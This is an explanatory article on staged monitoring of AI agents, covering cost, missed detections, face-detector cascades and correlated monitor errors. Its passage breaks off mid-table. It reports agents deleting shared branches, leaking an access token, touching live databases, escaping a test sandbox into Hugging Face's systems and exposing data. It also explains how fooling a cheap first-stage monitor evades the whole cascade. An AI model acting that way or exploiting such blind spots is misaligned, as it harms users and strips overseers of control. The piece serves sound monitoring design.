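# Staged monitoring of AI agents: what the theory of classifier cascades and sequential testing predicts about cost and missed detections

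## Why AI agents are monitored in stages

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. It reads its instructions, issues a command to a software tool, reads the result and chooses the next command, sometimes for hours with nobody checking the individual steps. A *monitor* is a program or second model that scores what the agent reads, writes or does, and can raise an alarm. In staged monitoring, a monitor that needs little computation checks every action, and a better one that needs more runs only on the actions the first flags as suspicious. Engineers call such a series of monitors a *cascade*. It saves a good deal of computation, but the better monitor never examines most of the agent's actions, so it cannot catch anything the first fails to flag. Estimating how much detection a developer gives up, and how much computation this saves, takes both mathematics and empirical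 data.

Developers have good reason to monitor their agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safeguard on the company's coding agent, lists incidents from an internal log. One agent deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, one uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live database. Anthropic attributes all of these to overeagerness. Other incidents have been more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for offensive hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of the code-hosting firm Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*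 cites an incident in which an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

### What a monitor reads, and what the reading costs

A monitor can use the agent's tool calls, which are the commands it issues, and the text of the user's messages, the agent's replies, its written reasoning (the "chain of thought") and the tools' output. If whoever runs the monitor also runs the model, the monitor can also use internal activations, the numbers that the agent's neural network computes to produce each word. The full sequence of an agent's steps on one task is its *trajectory*.

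Developers differ in how much of an agent's activity their monitors examine. Anthropic gives its classifier only the user's messages and the tool calls. It leaves out the agent's own prose, which might sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and tool outputs, through which hostile instructions get in. The automated investigators described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) examine tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity.

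A capable monitor is a language model, and the record it must read grows with every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which providers bill) and the monitor rereads the whole record after each one. After 100 steps the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the monitor has read 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 5.05 million tokens. Doubling the task to 200 steps roughly quadruples the total, to 20.1 million.

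Agents have the same problem, so their costs give some idea of what a monitor would cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding tasks use on average 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical single-round reasoning task, mainly because agents repeatedly send the same context to the model. *TraceLab* (2026) broke down the cost of coding agents at the providers' published prices. Rereading accumulated context made up 59.5 percent of the cost, even though providers charge only about a tenth of the normal rate for it. New input made up 29.2 percent, and the agents' output only 11.2 percent. At the same price per token, a monitor that read everything the agent reads and wrote almost nothing would cost nearly nine tenths as much as the agent.

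That is a rough inference, but it fits an estimate in another paper. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost. The paper concerns user prompts to Google's Gemini models, where the record is often much shorter than an agent's.

A developer can reduce the cost of monitoring by giving the monitor less to read, using a smaller model, or running the capable model less often. Staged monitoring runs a small monitor on everything so that the capable model can run rarely. The smallest candidate is an *activation probe*, a very small classifier that reads the agent's internal states. The agent computes those states anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

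OpenAI's internal system first runs activation classifiers on every token the model produces and escalates possible problems to more resource-intensive investigators. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the later layers as a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. In August 2026, OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, though this varied widely between workloads. It did not say how much compute the same coverage would need without stages, so the saving can only be guessed.

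### A million actions

Most monitors give each action a score and flag every action that scores above a *threshold*, which someone has to choose.

Suppose a company's agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day, 100 of which are harmful. The *base rate*, the share of all actions that are harmful, is 1 in 10,000. If a monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful actions, its *detection rate*, the share of harmful actions it flags, is 90 percent, and its *miss rate*, the share it lets through, is 10 percent. (Many papers call the detection rate "recall" or "true positive rate" and the miss rate "false negative rate.") If the monitor also flags 1 percent of the harmless actions, its *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is 1 percent.

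| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All actions | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The 90 real detections come with about 10,000 false alarms, so only one flagged action in 112 is harmful. This share is low because harmful actions are so rare. The monitor is still useful, because a flag is 90 times as probable on a harmful action as on a harmless one (statisticians call this number the *likelihood ratio*). A flag therefore raises the chance that an action is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 112.

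Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and detections. The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots this tradeoff, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis, the detection rate on the vertical axis, and one point for each threshold. When harm is this rare, only the extreme left edge of the curve matters. For half of all flagged actions to be harmful, a monitor that catches 90 harmful actions can raise at most 90 false alarms among 999,900 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 0.009 percent. Choosing a point on the curve requires judging which error is worse. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.

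The rarity of harmful actions also makes staged monitoring attractive. Suppose the monitor in the table is *stage 1*, which is cheap to run, and it passes every action it flags to *stage 2*, which costs more. The *escalation rate*, the share of all actions that stage 1 sends on, is just over 1 percent. The rest leave by an *early exit*, meaning the decision is made at stage 1 and stage 2 never runs. So stage 2 handles about 10,000 actions a day instead of a million. If half of all actions were harmful, the same stage 1 would escalate about 45 percent of them, and the saving would be far smaller.

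When harm is rare, nearly all escalations are false alarms, so the developer can lower stage 1's threshold a long way to catch more of it. Even at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, stage 2 would run on only about one action in twenty. But the 10 misses are spread among the 989,911 actions that stage 1 has cleared, about one in 99,000, and stage 2 never examines those actions.

### One command, two stages

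In one case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code. The agent listed the remote branches, which are stored on a server that colleagues share, built a pattern to match some of them and issued a shell command to delete the matches.

In a two-stage monitor, the command waits while stage 1 gives a quick verdict. Deleting things from a shared server looks dangerous, so stage 1 escalates. Stage 2 then spends more computation on the same request. It can take into account that the instruction was vague, that the deletion is destructive and irreversible, and that the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. It blocks the command. (Claude Code's classifier works roughly like this, with a one-word verdict first and written reasoning only if that verdict is to block.)

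A moment earlier, the agent had only listed the branches. Stage 1 would normally clear such a command at once, and the cascade saves money by not running stage 2 on it. But suppose the agent had put the deletion inside a script with an innocent name, and stage 1 had given that a low score too. Stage 2 might well have recognised the deletion, but later stages don't run on commands that stage 1 clears, so they can't correct its misses.

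### Three ways to join the stages

After stage 2 checks an action, the cascade must combine the two stages' results into one decision. Under the *veto rule*, it flags the action only if both stages flag it. Stage 2 can cancel stage 1's alarms but cannot add alarms on actions that stage 1 has cleared. The cascade therefore raises no more false alarms than either stage would alone, but it also makes no more detections.

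Under the *uncertainty band rule*, stage 1 decides by itself when its score is very low or very high, and cases in between go to stage 2, a language model whose verdict is final. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, treating a score at or below τ₁ as harmless and one at or above τ₂ as harmful. This lets stage 1 raise alarms that stage 2 would have cancelled. Some of these will be false, and others will catch harmful actions that stage 2 would have missed. If the developer sets τ₂ above the highest possible score, stage 1 can no longer raise alarms by itself, and the band rule becomes the veto rule.

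With *averaging*, the cascade flags an escalated action if the mean of the two monitors' scores is high enough. This can help when the monitors tend to make different mistakes. It requires stage 2 to produce a score on the same scale as stage 1, but the prompted language models in the Gemini work return only a yes or a no.

The rules can disagree about the same action. In the made-up cases below, stage 1 escalates at a score of 0.4 or more, the band ends at 0.8, and stage 2 and the average each flag at 0.5 or more.

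| Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score if run | Veto | Uncertainty band | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | Cleared | Flagged, stage 2 not run | Flagged (mean 0.60) |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | Cleared | Cleared | Flagged (mean 0.525) |
| 0.45 | 0.52 | Flagged | Flagged | Cleared (mean 0.485) |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | Cleared, stage 2 not run | Cleared, stage 2 not run | Cleared, stage 2 not run |

All three rules let the action in the bottom row through, although stage 2 would have flagged it with near certainty. The choice of rule affects only actions that score above the lower threshold. The best rule for those actions depends on how much the two monitors' errors overlap and what each monitor costs to run. *Optimally Combining Probe Monitors and Black Box Monitors* poses the general problem of combining several monitors with known performance and prices to get the highest detection rate within a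 fixed budget.

### Keeping the detection rate, compared with what?

A claim that a cascade "keeps its detection rate" is incomplete without a stated alternative to compare it with. A precise comparison covers the share of harmful actions each arrangement flags at a given false alarm rate and how much compute each uses. At least three alternatives are reasonable, and the same cascade can do well against one and badly against another.

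In the earlier example of a million actions, stage 1 flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones. If stage 2 would flag 80 of those 100 when run on every action, and stage 1 also flags 76 of those 80, then the cascade catches 76 under the veto rule.

The cascade has kept 76 of the 80 detections that stage 2 would make if it ran on everything, or 95 percent. This share is the *retention*, the fraction of harmful cases stage 2 would catch that stage 1 passes on to it. Retention isolates the effect of early exits on detection, so it is the natural measure for a developer who would run the expensive monitor on everything if they could afford to. Under the band rule, a cascade can miss fewer harmful cases than stage 2 alone because stage 1 also raises alarms, and Kramár and colleagues report a cascade with a lower miss rate than its language model alone.

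The cascade can be compared fairly with stage 1 alone only when both run at the same false alarm rate. Stage 1 alone makes 90 detections and the cascade makes 76, but stage 1 also raises 9,999 false alarms. If stage 2 cancels 99% of those, about 100 remain. Stage 1 alone would need a much higher threshold to raise so few, and at that threshold it might make far fewer than 76 detections.

Human approval is the hardest of the three to measure. Claude Code by default asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93 percent of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention. It does not report what share of harmful actions users refuse, and the acceptance rate alone cannot show this, because if one action in 10,000 were harmful, a flawless reviewer would still accept 99.99 percent. Anthropic calls the classifier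 a substantial improvement for people who had switched the prompts off altogether, but "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

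## Detector cascades: the Viola–Jones face detector and its successors

Much of what engineers know about cascades comes from work on photographs. A program that looks for faces in a picture must test many small regions, and nearly all of them contain no face. Like an agent monitor, it searches for something rare with limited resources. Paul Viola and Michael Jones built the best-known solution, a detector described first in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001) and more fully in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004). It processed 15 small images per second on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, and most later research on cascades builds on it.

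### Millions of windows, a few hundred faces

The detector slides a square window across the picture and decides at each position whether the window holds a face. Because faces vary in size, the window starts at 24 by 24 pixels and grows by a quarter after each pass. Viola and Jones tested the detector on a standard set of 130 photographs containing 507 faces. The search covered 75,081,800 windows, or about 148,000 for each face.

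To judge a window, the detector computes *features*, each of which is the total brightness of one rectangle of pixels minus that of a neighbouring rectangle. The most useful feature compares a band across the eyes, which is usually darker, with a band across the upper cheeks. The next compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose. Viola and Jones found a way to make these features very quick to compute. A single pass over the picture stores, for every point, the sum of all pixels above it and to its left. The sum inside a rectangle of any size then takes four look-ups.

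Even the best single features were wrong 10 to 30 percent of the time, so Viola and Jones combined many of them by *boosting*, using an algorithm called AdaBoost. AdaBoost first picks the feature that makes the fewest mistakes on a set of labelled examples, out of about 160,000 possible features. It then gives more weight to the examples that this feature got wrong, picks the best feature for the reweighted set, and repeats. The final classifier adds up the votes of the chosen features, giving more weight to the more accurate ones, and reports a face if the total reaches a threshold.

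A boosted classifier with 200 features found 95 percent of faces and raised a false alarm on one window in 14,084. At that rate, 75 million windows would produce about 5,300 false alarms, or 41 per photograph. Viola and Jones thought a practical detector needed a rate closer to one in a million. Adding features would have helped, but the classifier already took 0.7 seconds per picture, and every extra feature would have added work on every window.

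### Training a chain of classifiers

The cascade replaces a single large classifier with a chain of smaller ones. Any stage can reject a window, and the later stages then skip it. A window counts as a face only if it passes every stage.

Before training, the designer sets the lowest detection rate and the highest false alarm rate to accept from a single stage, and a target false alarm rate for the whole cascade. The program then builds a stage, starting with one feature. AdaBoost aims to minimize total errors, giving a missed face no more weight than a false alarm. That is the wrong balance for an early stage, so the program lowers the threshold until enough faces in a separate validation set pass. If too many non-faces also pass, the program adds a feature, retrains the stage and readjusts the threshold, repeating this until the stage meets both of the single-stage limits.

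The program then discards its old examples of non-faces. It runs the cascade built so far over pictures known to contain no faces and uses whatever the cascade wrongly passes, its false alarms, as the non-face examples for the next stage. It stops adding stages when the cascade as a whole reaches its target false alarm rate.

For the final detector, Viola and Jones used 4,916 hand-labelled faces and about 9,500 pictures without faces, which contained some 350 million windows. A single classifier could not have trained on that many examples, but each stage of the cascade after the first trained on at most 6,000 of them, all windows that the earlier stages had mistaken for faces. Later stages face a harder task because the easy cases are gone, so they need more features and, at the same detection rate, have a higher false-alarm rate on the windows that reach them.

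### The product rule

Let d₁ be the share of faces that stage 1 passes, and d₂ the share of *those* faces that stage 2 passes. Of 1,000 faces, 1,000 × d₁ reach stage 2 and 1,000 × d₁ × d₂ pass it. The same reasoning applies to every further stage and to the non-faces. For a cascade of K stages, the overall detection rate D and false alarm rate F are therefore

D = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K

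where each rate is conditional on having passed all the earlier stages. The rule does not assume that the stages make independent errors. It does rule out a tempting shortcut, which is to test each stage separately on all cases and multiply the results. In the earlier example of 100 harmful agent actions, stage 1 flagged 90 and stage 2 alone would have flagged 80. Multiplying 90 percent by 80 percent gives 72 detections, but the cascade made 76. Stage 2 flagged 76 of the 90 actions that reached it, so its conditional rate was 84.4 percent.

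Viola and Jones illustrate the rule with ten stages, each of which passes 99 percent of the faces and 30 percent of the non-faces that reach it. Each stage would be useless by itself, but the full cascade passes about 90 percent of faces (D = 0.99¹⁰) and only about six non-faces in a million (F = 0.30¹⁰). On the 75 million test windows, that would leave about 440 false alarms instead of 5,300.

The 99 percent detection rate for each stage is the demanding requirement. If each stage passed 95 percent of faces, a respectable rate for a single classifier, ten stages would find only 60 percent of them. The training loop therefore lowers thresholds to keep detection high and uses many stages to remove false alarms.

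Saberian and Vasconcelos (2014) point out in *Boosting Algorithms for Detector Cascade Learning* that a designer can always reduce false alarms by adding stages, though this takes more computation. But the cascade's detection rate D is the product of the stages' detection rates, none of which can be greater than 1, so D can never exceed the first stage's rate, d₁, however good the later stages are.

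Viola and Jones ran into this limit when they drew their detector's ROC curve. They raised the detection rate by lowering the last stage's threshold, but once that stage passed everything, lowering it further had no effect. To detect more faces, they then had to lower the threshold of the stage before it, and so on back through the cascade. The gains soon became tiny. The detector found 76.1 percent of faces at 10 false alarms, 91.4 percent at 50 and 93.9 percent at 167. At 422 false alarms it found 94.1 percent, which is about one more face for 255 more false alarms.

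### What the detector saved

The two papers describe slightly different versions of the detector.

| | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | 38 | 38 |
| Features in all stages together | 6,061 | 6,060 |
| Features in stage 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average features computed per window | 10 | 8 |
| False alarm rate of a two-feature classifier tuned to pass all validation faces | 40% | 50% |

An average of 8 features out of 6,060 is a remarkable saving, and a short formula explains it. If stage i has nᵢ features and passes a share pᵢ of the windows that reach it, the average number of features computed per window is

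N = n₁ + n₂p₁ + n₃p₁p₂ + …

Because faces are rare, pᵢ is nearly equal to the stage's false alarm rate. In the 2004 detector, stage 1 computes 2 features and passes about half of all windows to stage 2, which computes 10. Together, these stages compute an average of 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 features per window. By these rounded figures, the other 36 stages add only about one feature per window, although they contain more than 6,000 features.

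The fairest test of the cascade itself is a smaller experiment in the 2004 paper. Viola and Jones compared a single 200-feature classifier with a cascade of ten 20-feature stages. The two ROC curves were almost the same, and the cascade was nearly ten times as fast. That was about the largest speedup possible, because every window has to go through the 20 features of stage 1, so stage 1 must have rejected nearly all the non-faces. The single classifier also benefited from training on hard non-faces that the cascade had found. Those examples would have been difficult to choose without a cascade.

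The cascade's results were more mixed against other teams' detectors. The full 38-stage cascade was about 15 times as fast as the Rowley–Baluja–Kanade detector, which used a quick neural network to find candidates and a slower one to check them. At 95 false alarms, the cascade also found more faces (92.9 percent against 89.2), but at 10 false alarms it found fewer (76.1 percent against 83.2). A detector by Schneiderman and Kanade found 94.4 percent of faces at 65 false alarms, compared with the cascade's 92.0 percent, but the cascade was about 600 times as fast. For many uses, that speed was well worth missing a dozen more faces out of 507.

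### Carrying the score forward

The original design had some weaknesses. Each stage started its vote count from zero, so a window that had easily passed the previous stage had no advantage over one that had barely passed. The designer also had to choose the number of stages and their targets. A common default was 20 stages, each with a detection rate of 99.5 percent and a false alarm rate of 50 percent. By the product rule, that gives 90 percent detection and about one false alarm per million windows, but Saberian and Vasconcelos note that there is nothing special about these values. If a late stage could not meet its targets, the designer had to rebuild earlier ones.

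Bourdev and Brandt (2005), in *Robust Object Detection via Soft Cascade*, kept the early exits but removed the separate stages. A *soft cascade* is one long boosted classifier that keeps a running total of the votes. After each feature, it rejects the image window if the total is below the threshold for that point. A face that scores poorly on one feature can still pass if it scored well on earlier ones. The designer can train the classifier once and then adjust the thresholds for a desired detection rate, false alarm rate or speed. Rejection is still final, however, and the designer must choose a threshold for every feature. Bourdev and Brandt used a family of exponential curves to set how many faces could be wrongly rejected at each point.

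Zhang and Viola, in *Multiple-Instance Pruning For Learning Efficient Cascade Detectors*, objected that this and earlier methods did not determine which faces to give up. (One of those methods, WaldBoost, took its thresholds from sequential testing.) Zhang and Viola gave up only the faces that the complete classifier would reject anyway. They ran all the features on the training faces, kept the faces that the complete classifier accepted, and recorded each one's running total after every feature. They then set the threshold after each feature to the lowest total among these faces. On the training data, stopping early therefore missed no face that the complete classifier would have detected.

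This simple version needed an average of 35.8 features per window at a setting that found 94.6 percent of the test faces. A second version used the fact that each face appears in tens of slightly shifted windows, any one of which is enough to find it. Zhang and Viola set the thresholds so that at least one good window per face survived, which reduced the average to 16.1 features. They saw no practical loss of accuracy on the test photographs, but their guarantee covers only the training data.

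Their method can be adapted to agent monitoring. To decide how low to set stage 1's threshold, a developer can run stage 2 on a sample of actions and check the stage 1 scores of the ones it flags. This shows which of stage 2's detections would be lost at a given threshold without requiring a human label for every action, but it doesn't show what both stages miss.

### Putting a price on computation

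Later researchers made computing cost part of the training itself. Lefakis and Fleuret (2010), in *Joint Cascade Optimization Using a Product of Boosted Classifiers*, trained all the stages together, treating each stage's output as a probability and the cascade's output as the product. Saberian and Vasconcelos added an explicit charge for computation. Their algorithm, FCBoost, minimises

classification loss + η × average computing cost,

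where a larger η makes computation more expensive relative to errors. At each step, the algorithm tries improving every existing stage and also adding a new one, and it keeps the change that lowers the total most. The number of stages therefore comes out of the training.

On the standard face photographs, FCBoost found 91 percent of faces at 100 false alarms and computed 11.4 features per window. A Viola–Jones cascade that Saberian and Vasconcelos trained for comparison found 83 percent and computed 45.3. The original Viola–Jones detector did better than both, with a reported 92.9 percent at 95 false alarms and about 8 features per window, though the training data differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Viola and Jones had tuned their cascade by trial and error, whereas FCBoost's advantage seems to be over a cascade with default settings. Coming close to the tuned detector without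 the manual work is useful, but it is a smaller achievement than outperforming it would be.

In another experiment, Saberian and Vasconcelos compared two FCBoost cascades with an ordinary boosted classifier that computed 50 features for every window. The better cascade used 76.5 percent less computation, but its error rate was 4.51 percent, compared with 4.03 percent for the ordinary classifier. They also varied the penalty for missed faces. A heavier penalty raised both the detection rate and the amount of computation, because the cascade rejected fewer windows early and more non-faces reached the computationally intensive stages.

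In face detection, every feature takes about the same amount of computation, but in web search some features are simple table look-ups and others take up to 200 times as much. In *Classifier Cascade for Minimizing Feature Evaluation Cost*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2012) trained the stages and exit thresholds of a web search cascade jointly, with a penalty for each feature based on the computation it required and the share of documents that would reach it. On data from Yahoo's search engine, this reduced average computation by about a factor of ten with only a marginal loss of precision. Training also disabled six of the ten initial stages.

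Most low-cost features ended up in the first stage, but so did a few costing 100 or 150 units. An expensive check can be worth running on every case if it lets many more cases exit early. Earlier methods that assigned features to stages by cost could not find this solution, and Chen and colleagues found that they performed rather poorly. For agent monitors, this means that choosing the lowest-cost first stage does not necessarily minimize the cost of the whole cascade.

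The accuracy result is harder to transfer to monitoring because Chen and colleagues measured how many of the top five search results were relevant. A search engine can miss a relevant page and still fill the top five with other relevant ones, but a monitor that misses a harmful action cannot make up for it by catching a different one.

Xu, Kusner and colleagues (2014), in *Classifier Cascades and Trees for Minimizing Feature Evaluation Cost*, built trees of classifiers, in which different inputs follow different paths and need different features. They still considered a plain cascade particularly useful when one class is much rarer than the other. The same budgeting problem also arises with newer models. *Semantic Data Processing with Holistic Data Understanding* (2026) describes a system that classifies some records with an expensive method and the rest with a cheaper one, setting the thresholds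 to stay within the user's budget.

In computer vision, neural networks have since replaced detectors of the Viola–Jones type, which remain in use mainly where computing power is scarce.

### From faces to agent actions

Some of the conditions that made the face detector work also hold for AI agents. Harmful actions are rare, and informative features that take little compute seem to exist. Viola and Jones did one computation per picture that all their features could share, much as an activation probe reuses the activations the agent has already computed.

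Harmless examples are plentiful too, so a developer can train each stage on the earlier stages' false alarms. But Viola and Jones used pictures that someone had checked by hand for faces, and nobody has checked a million agent actions like that. Any unnoticed misbehaviour among them would be labelled harmless in the training set, and the next stage would learn to let it pass.

Labelled examples of harm are much scarcer. Viola and Jones had nearly 5,000 faces, while a company may have only a handful of real incidents and have to invent the rest. With so few, it cannot check whether a stage meets its detection target. Suppose stage 1 flags all 20 of a company's recorded incidents. A stage with a true detection rate of only 90 percent would flag all 20 about 12 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence for a rate of 99 percent.

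The suspicious steps an agent may take during a harmful task are roughly equivalent to the repeated windows around each face. If there are several, the monitor needs to catch only one of these steps, provided it does so before the damage is done. This doesn't help when a single command does all the harm, as with the deleted branches.

Faces also change very little over time, and the detector depended on this. It became unreliable when a face was tilted by more than about 15 degrees, and it sometimes failed when a face was strongly backlit. Agents change much faster, as they get new tools and new kinds of task. A developer who replaces the underlying model may also have to retrain the probe, since the new model's activations can be quite different.

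Finally, the people in the test photographs were not trying to avoid detection. Viola and Jones report that the detector usually fails when something covers the eyes, which both features of its first stage rely on. This is a minor defect when sorting photographs, but anyone who knew about it could escape detection by covering their eyes. An attacker who plants instructions for an agent, or a capable agent working against its developer, can look for similar gaps in a monitor. Because rejection is final, fooling the first stage is enough. The product rule still holds, but d₁ is now the detection rate on actions chosen to fool stage 1, which may be far below the rate the developer measured on ordinary examples.

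## How much detection two stages keep, and at what cost

The face detector had 38 stages, but two are enough to work out what a cascade of agent monitors saves and what it misses. Extra stages may not add much. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, built cascades from a pool of eight language models and tested them on five sets of questions in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model on the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models did not improve on two in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points.

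### The cost formula

Let c₁ be the cost of running stage 1 on one case and c₂ the cost of running stage 2. Stage 1 runs on every case and stage 2 on a share e, the escalation rate, so the average cost per case is c₁ + e × c₂. Running stage 2 on everything would cost c₂ per case. Dividing one by the other gives

relative cost = r + e, where r = c₁ / c₂.

Stage 2 alone therefore costs 1/(r + e) times as much as the cascade. Since r and e are never negative, this ratio can't exceed the smaller of 1/r and 1/e.

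Suppose stage 1 is a small language model that costs a third as much as stage 2 and escalates 10 percent of cases. The relative cost, compared with running stage 2 on every case, is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, a 2.3-fold saving. If stage 1 is an activation probe instead, it adds almost nothing to the total, because Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's. At an escalation rate of 5.5 percent, the probe cascade's saving is 18-fold, and halving that rate would double the saving. With the small language model, the saving would be only threefold even if stage 1 escalated nothing.

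If running stage 2 on everything cost 90 percent as much as running the agent, as estimated earlier, the first cascade would add 39 percent to the cost of running the agent and the second about 5 percent.

*StepShield* (2026) applies the same formula to individual agent steps. Its stage 1 is a set of fixed text patterns that cost almost nothing to run, and it settles 74.2 percent of steps. A language model judges the other 25.8 percent, which cuts the cost by a factor of 3.9. Raising the rate of rogue behaviour from 1 to 20 percent increased the escalation rate only from 25.1 to 26.9 percent. The saving is therefore quite stable, but it would be just as large if stage 1 had wrongly cleared every rogue step it settled.

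The formula assumes that running stage 2 costs as much on an escalated case as on an average one. If agents attract suspicion mostly late in long tasks, the escalated records will be longer than average. If they are twice as long, the relative cost rises to r + 2e and the saving falls from 18-fold to ninefold.

### What both stages catch

Now let d₁ and d₂ be the detection rates that stages 1 and 2 would have if each ran on every harmful case. In the product rule for face detectors, d₂ covered only the cases that reached stage 2. Under the veto rule, the cascade's detection rate D is the share of harmful cases that both stages flag.

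In the running example, stage 1 flags 90 of 100 harmful actions and stage 2 would flag 80. The cascade can't catch more than 80, because stage 2 has to flag every one of them. Nor can it catch fewer than 70. The stages miss 10 and 20 actions, and even if they never miss the same one, that makes 30 misses in all. In general,

max(0, d₁ + d₂ − 1) ≤ D ≤ min(d₁, d₂).

Nothing narrower follows from the two rates alone. Multiplying them, the shortcut that gave 72 detections earlier, is right only if the stages' misses are independent. The exact formula adds a correction:

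D = d₁ × d₂ + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two stages tend to flag the same harmful cases. Veterinary researchers use this formula in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of blood and faecal tests for a disease of sheep. In the running example the cascade caught 76 actions, so the covariance is 0.04. Medical researchers often set it to zero because that simplifies the mathematics and because test manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on each other, according to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*.

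The same bounds apply to false alarms and can be wide. The earlier example assumed that stage 2 cancels 99 percent of stage 1's 9,999 false alarms. Suppose instead we know only that stage 2 flags 1 percent of all harmless actions. About 100 false alarms survive if the two stages' errors on harmless actions are independent, but all 9,999 survive if both stages flag exactly the same harmless actions.

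Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call the veto rule "believe the negative". The rule detects more patients with the disease when the two tests tend to agree on those patients, and it produces more false alarms when they tend to agree on healthy ones. A developer would therefore want two monitors that flag the same harmful actions but raise false alarms on different harmless ones.

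### Retention

The running example in full looks like this:

| 100 harmful actions | Stage 2 would flag | Stage 2 would miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 flags | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Stage 1 clears | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Retention is D/d₂, or 95 percent. This is higher than stage 1's detection rate of 90 percent because stage 2 would have missed six of the ten harmful actions that stage 1 misses. A developer who switches from running stage 2 on everything to this cascade therefore loses only four detections. The 14 harmful actions that stage 2 wrongly clears don't lower retention, because running stage 2 on everything would miss them too.

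If stages 1 and 2 have detection rates d₁ and d₂, retention must lie between (d₁ + d₂ − 1)/d₂ and d₁/d₂, with any limit below 0 raised to 0 and any limit above 1 lowered to 1. In the example, the range is 87.5 to 100 percent. If stage 2 caught 99 percent of harm instead of 80 percent, the range would shrink to 89.9 to 90.9 percent. Stage 1's detection rate is therefore a good estimate of retention when stage 2 is nearly perfect, but it becomes less reliable as stage 2 misses more harm.

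Someone who evaluates stage 2 only on escalated cases will also overestimate how well it detects harmful actions. It catches 84 percent of the harmful actions that reach it, but it would catch only 4 of the 10 that stage 1 clears. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in medicine. When two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first than among those who tested negative.

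### Shared blind spots

Retention can also rise because stage 2 gets worse. Suppose the developer replaces stage 2 with a model that flags the same 76 escalated actions but would miss the four unescalated ones that the old model would have caught. Stage 2's detection rate falls from 80 to 76 percent, and retention rises from 95 to 100 percent, but the cascade still catches the same 76 of 100 actions. A report that gives retention should therefore also give stage 2's own detection rate.

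An old argument from software engineering suggests that monitors will share blind spots. Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the results. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled how such programs fail together. Their main idea, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, is that some inputs are harder than others for every program.

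Applied to monitors, let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen monitor misses a particular harm. Two monitors that different teams built separately both miss it with probability θ². Averaged over all harms,

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The chance of a joint miss is therefore higher than the product of the miss rates unless every harm is equally hard to detect. If each monitor misses 1 percent of one half of harms and 19 percent of the other half, its average miss rate is 10 percent. Two independent monitors would both miss 1 percent of harms, but the formula gives 1.8 percent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review this research in *Modelling software design diversity* and report that independence between separately built programs has turned out "not to be tenable" and that the actual dependence is hard to measure.

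The formula assumes that both monitors find the same harms hard. Pairing a probe with a language model might avoid this, because they work so differently, but that difference may not be enough. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text, with three fast language models at grading essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were independent. Some of these may not be real errors, since the human graders often disagreed on the same items. Cascades with Jev as stage 1 often cut costs by more than half, but they beat the best single grader by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen on the test data.

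It is also unclear whether using a stage 2 model from a different company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same one. Using better models may not help either, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

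None of these studies compared a probe with a language model on harmful agent actions. Kramár and colleagues came closest, testing on user prompts about hacking. Their best cascade beat its language model used alone, so the probe must have been right on some prompts that the language model got wrong.

### The price of escalating less

A developer can always save more by raising stage 1's threshold. How much detection is lost depends on how well stage 1 separates harmful from harmless cases. As a rough illustration, suppose the scores of both have bell-shaped distributions of the same width, with the harmful one centred three standard deviations higher. Since harm is rare, the escalation rate is almost equal to stage 1's false alarm rate.

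| Escalation rate | Harmful cases escalated | Saving if r is near 0 | Saving if r is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 5 times | 1.9 times |
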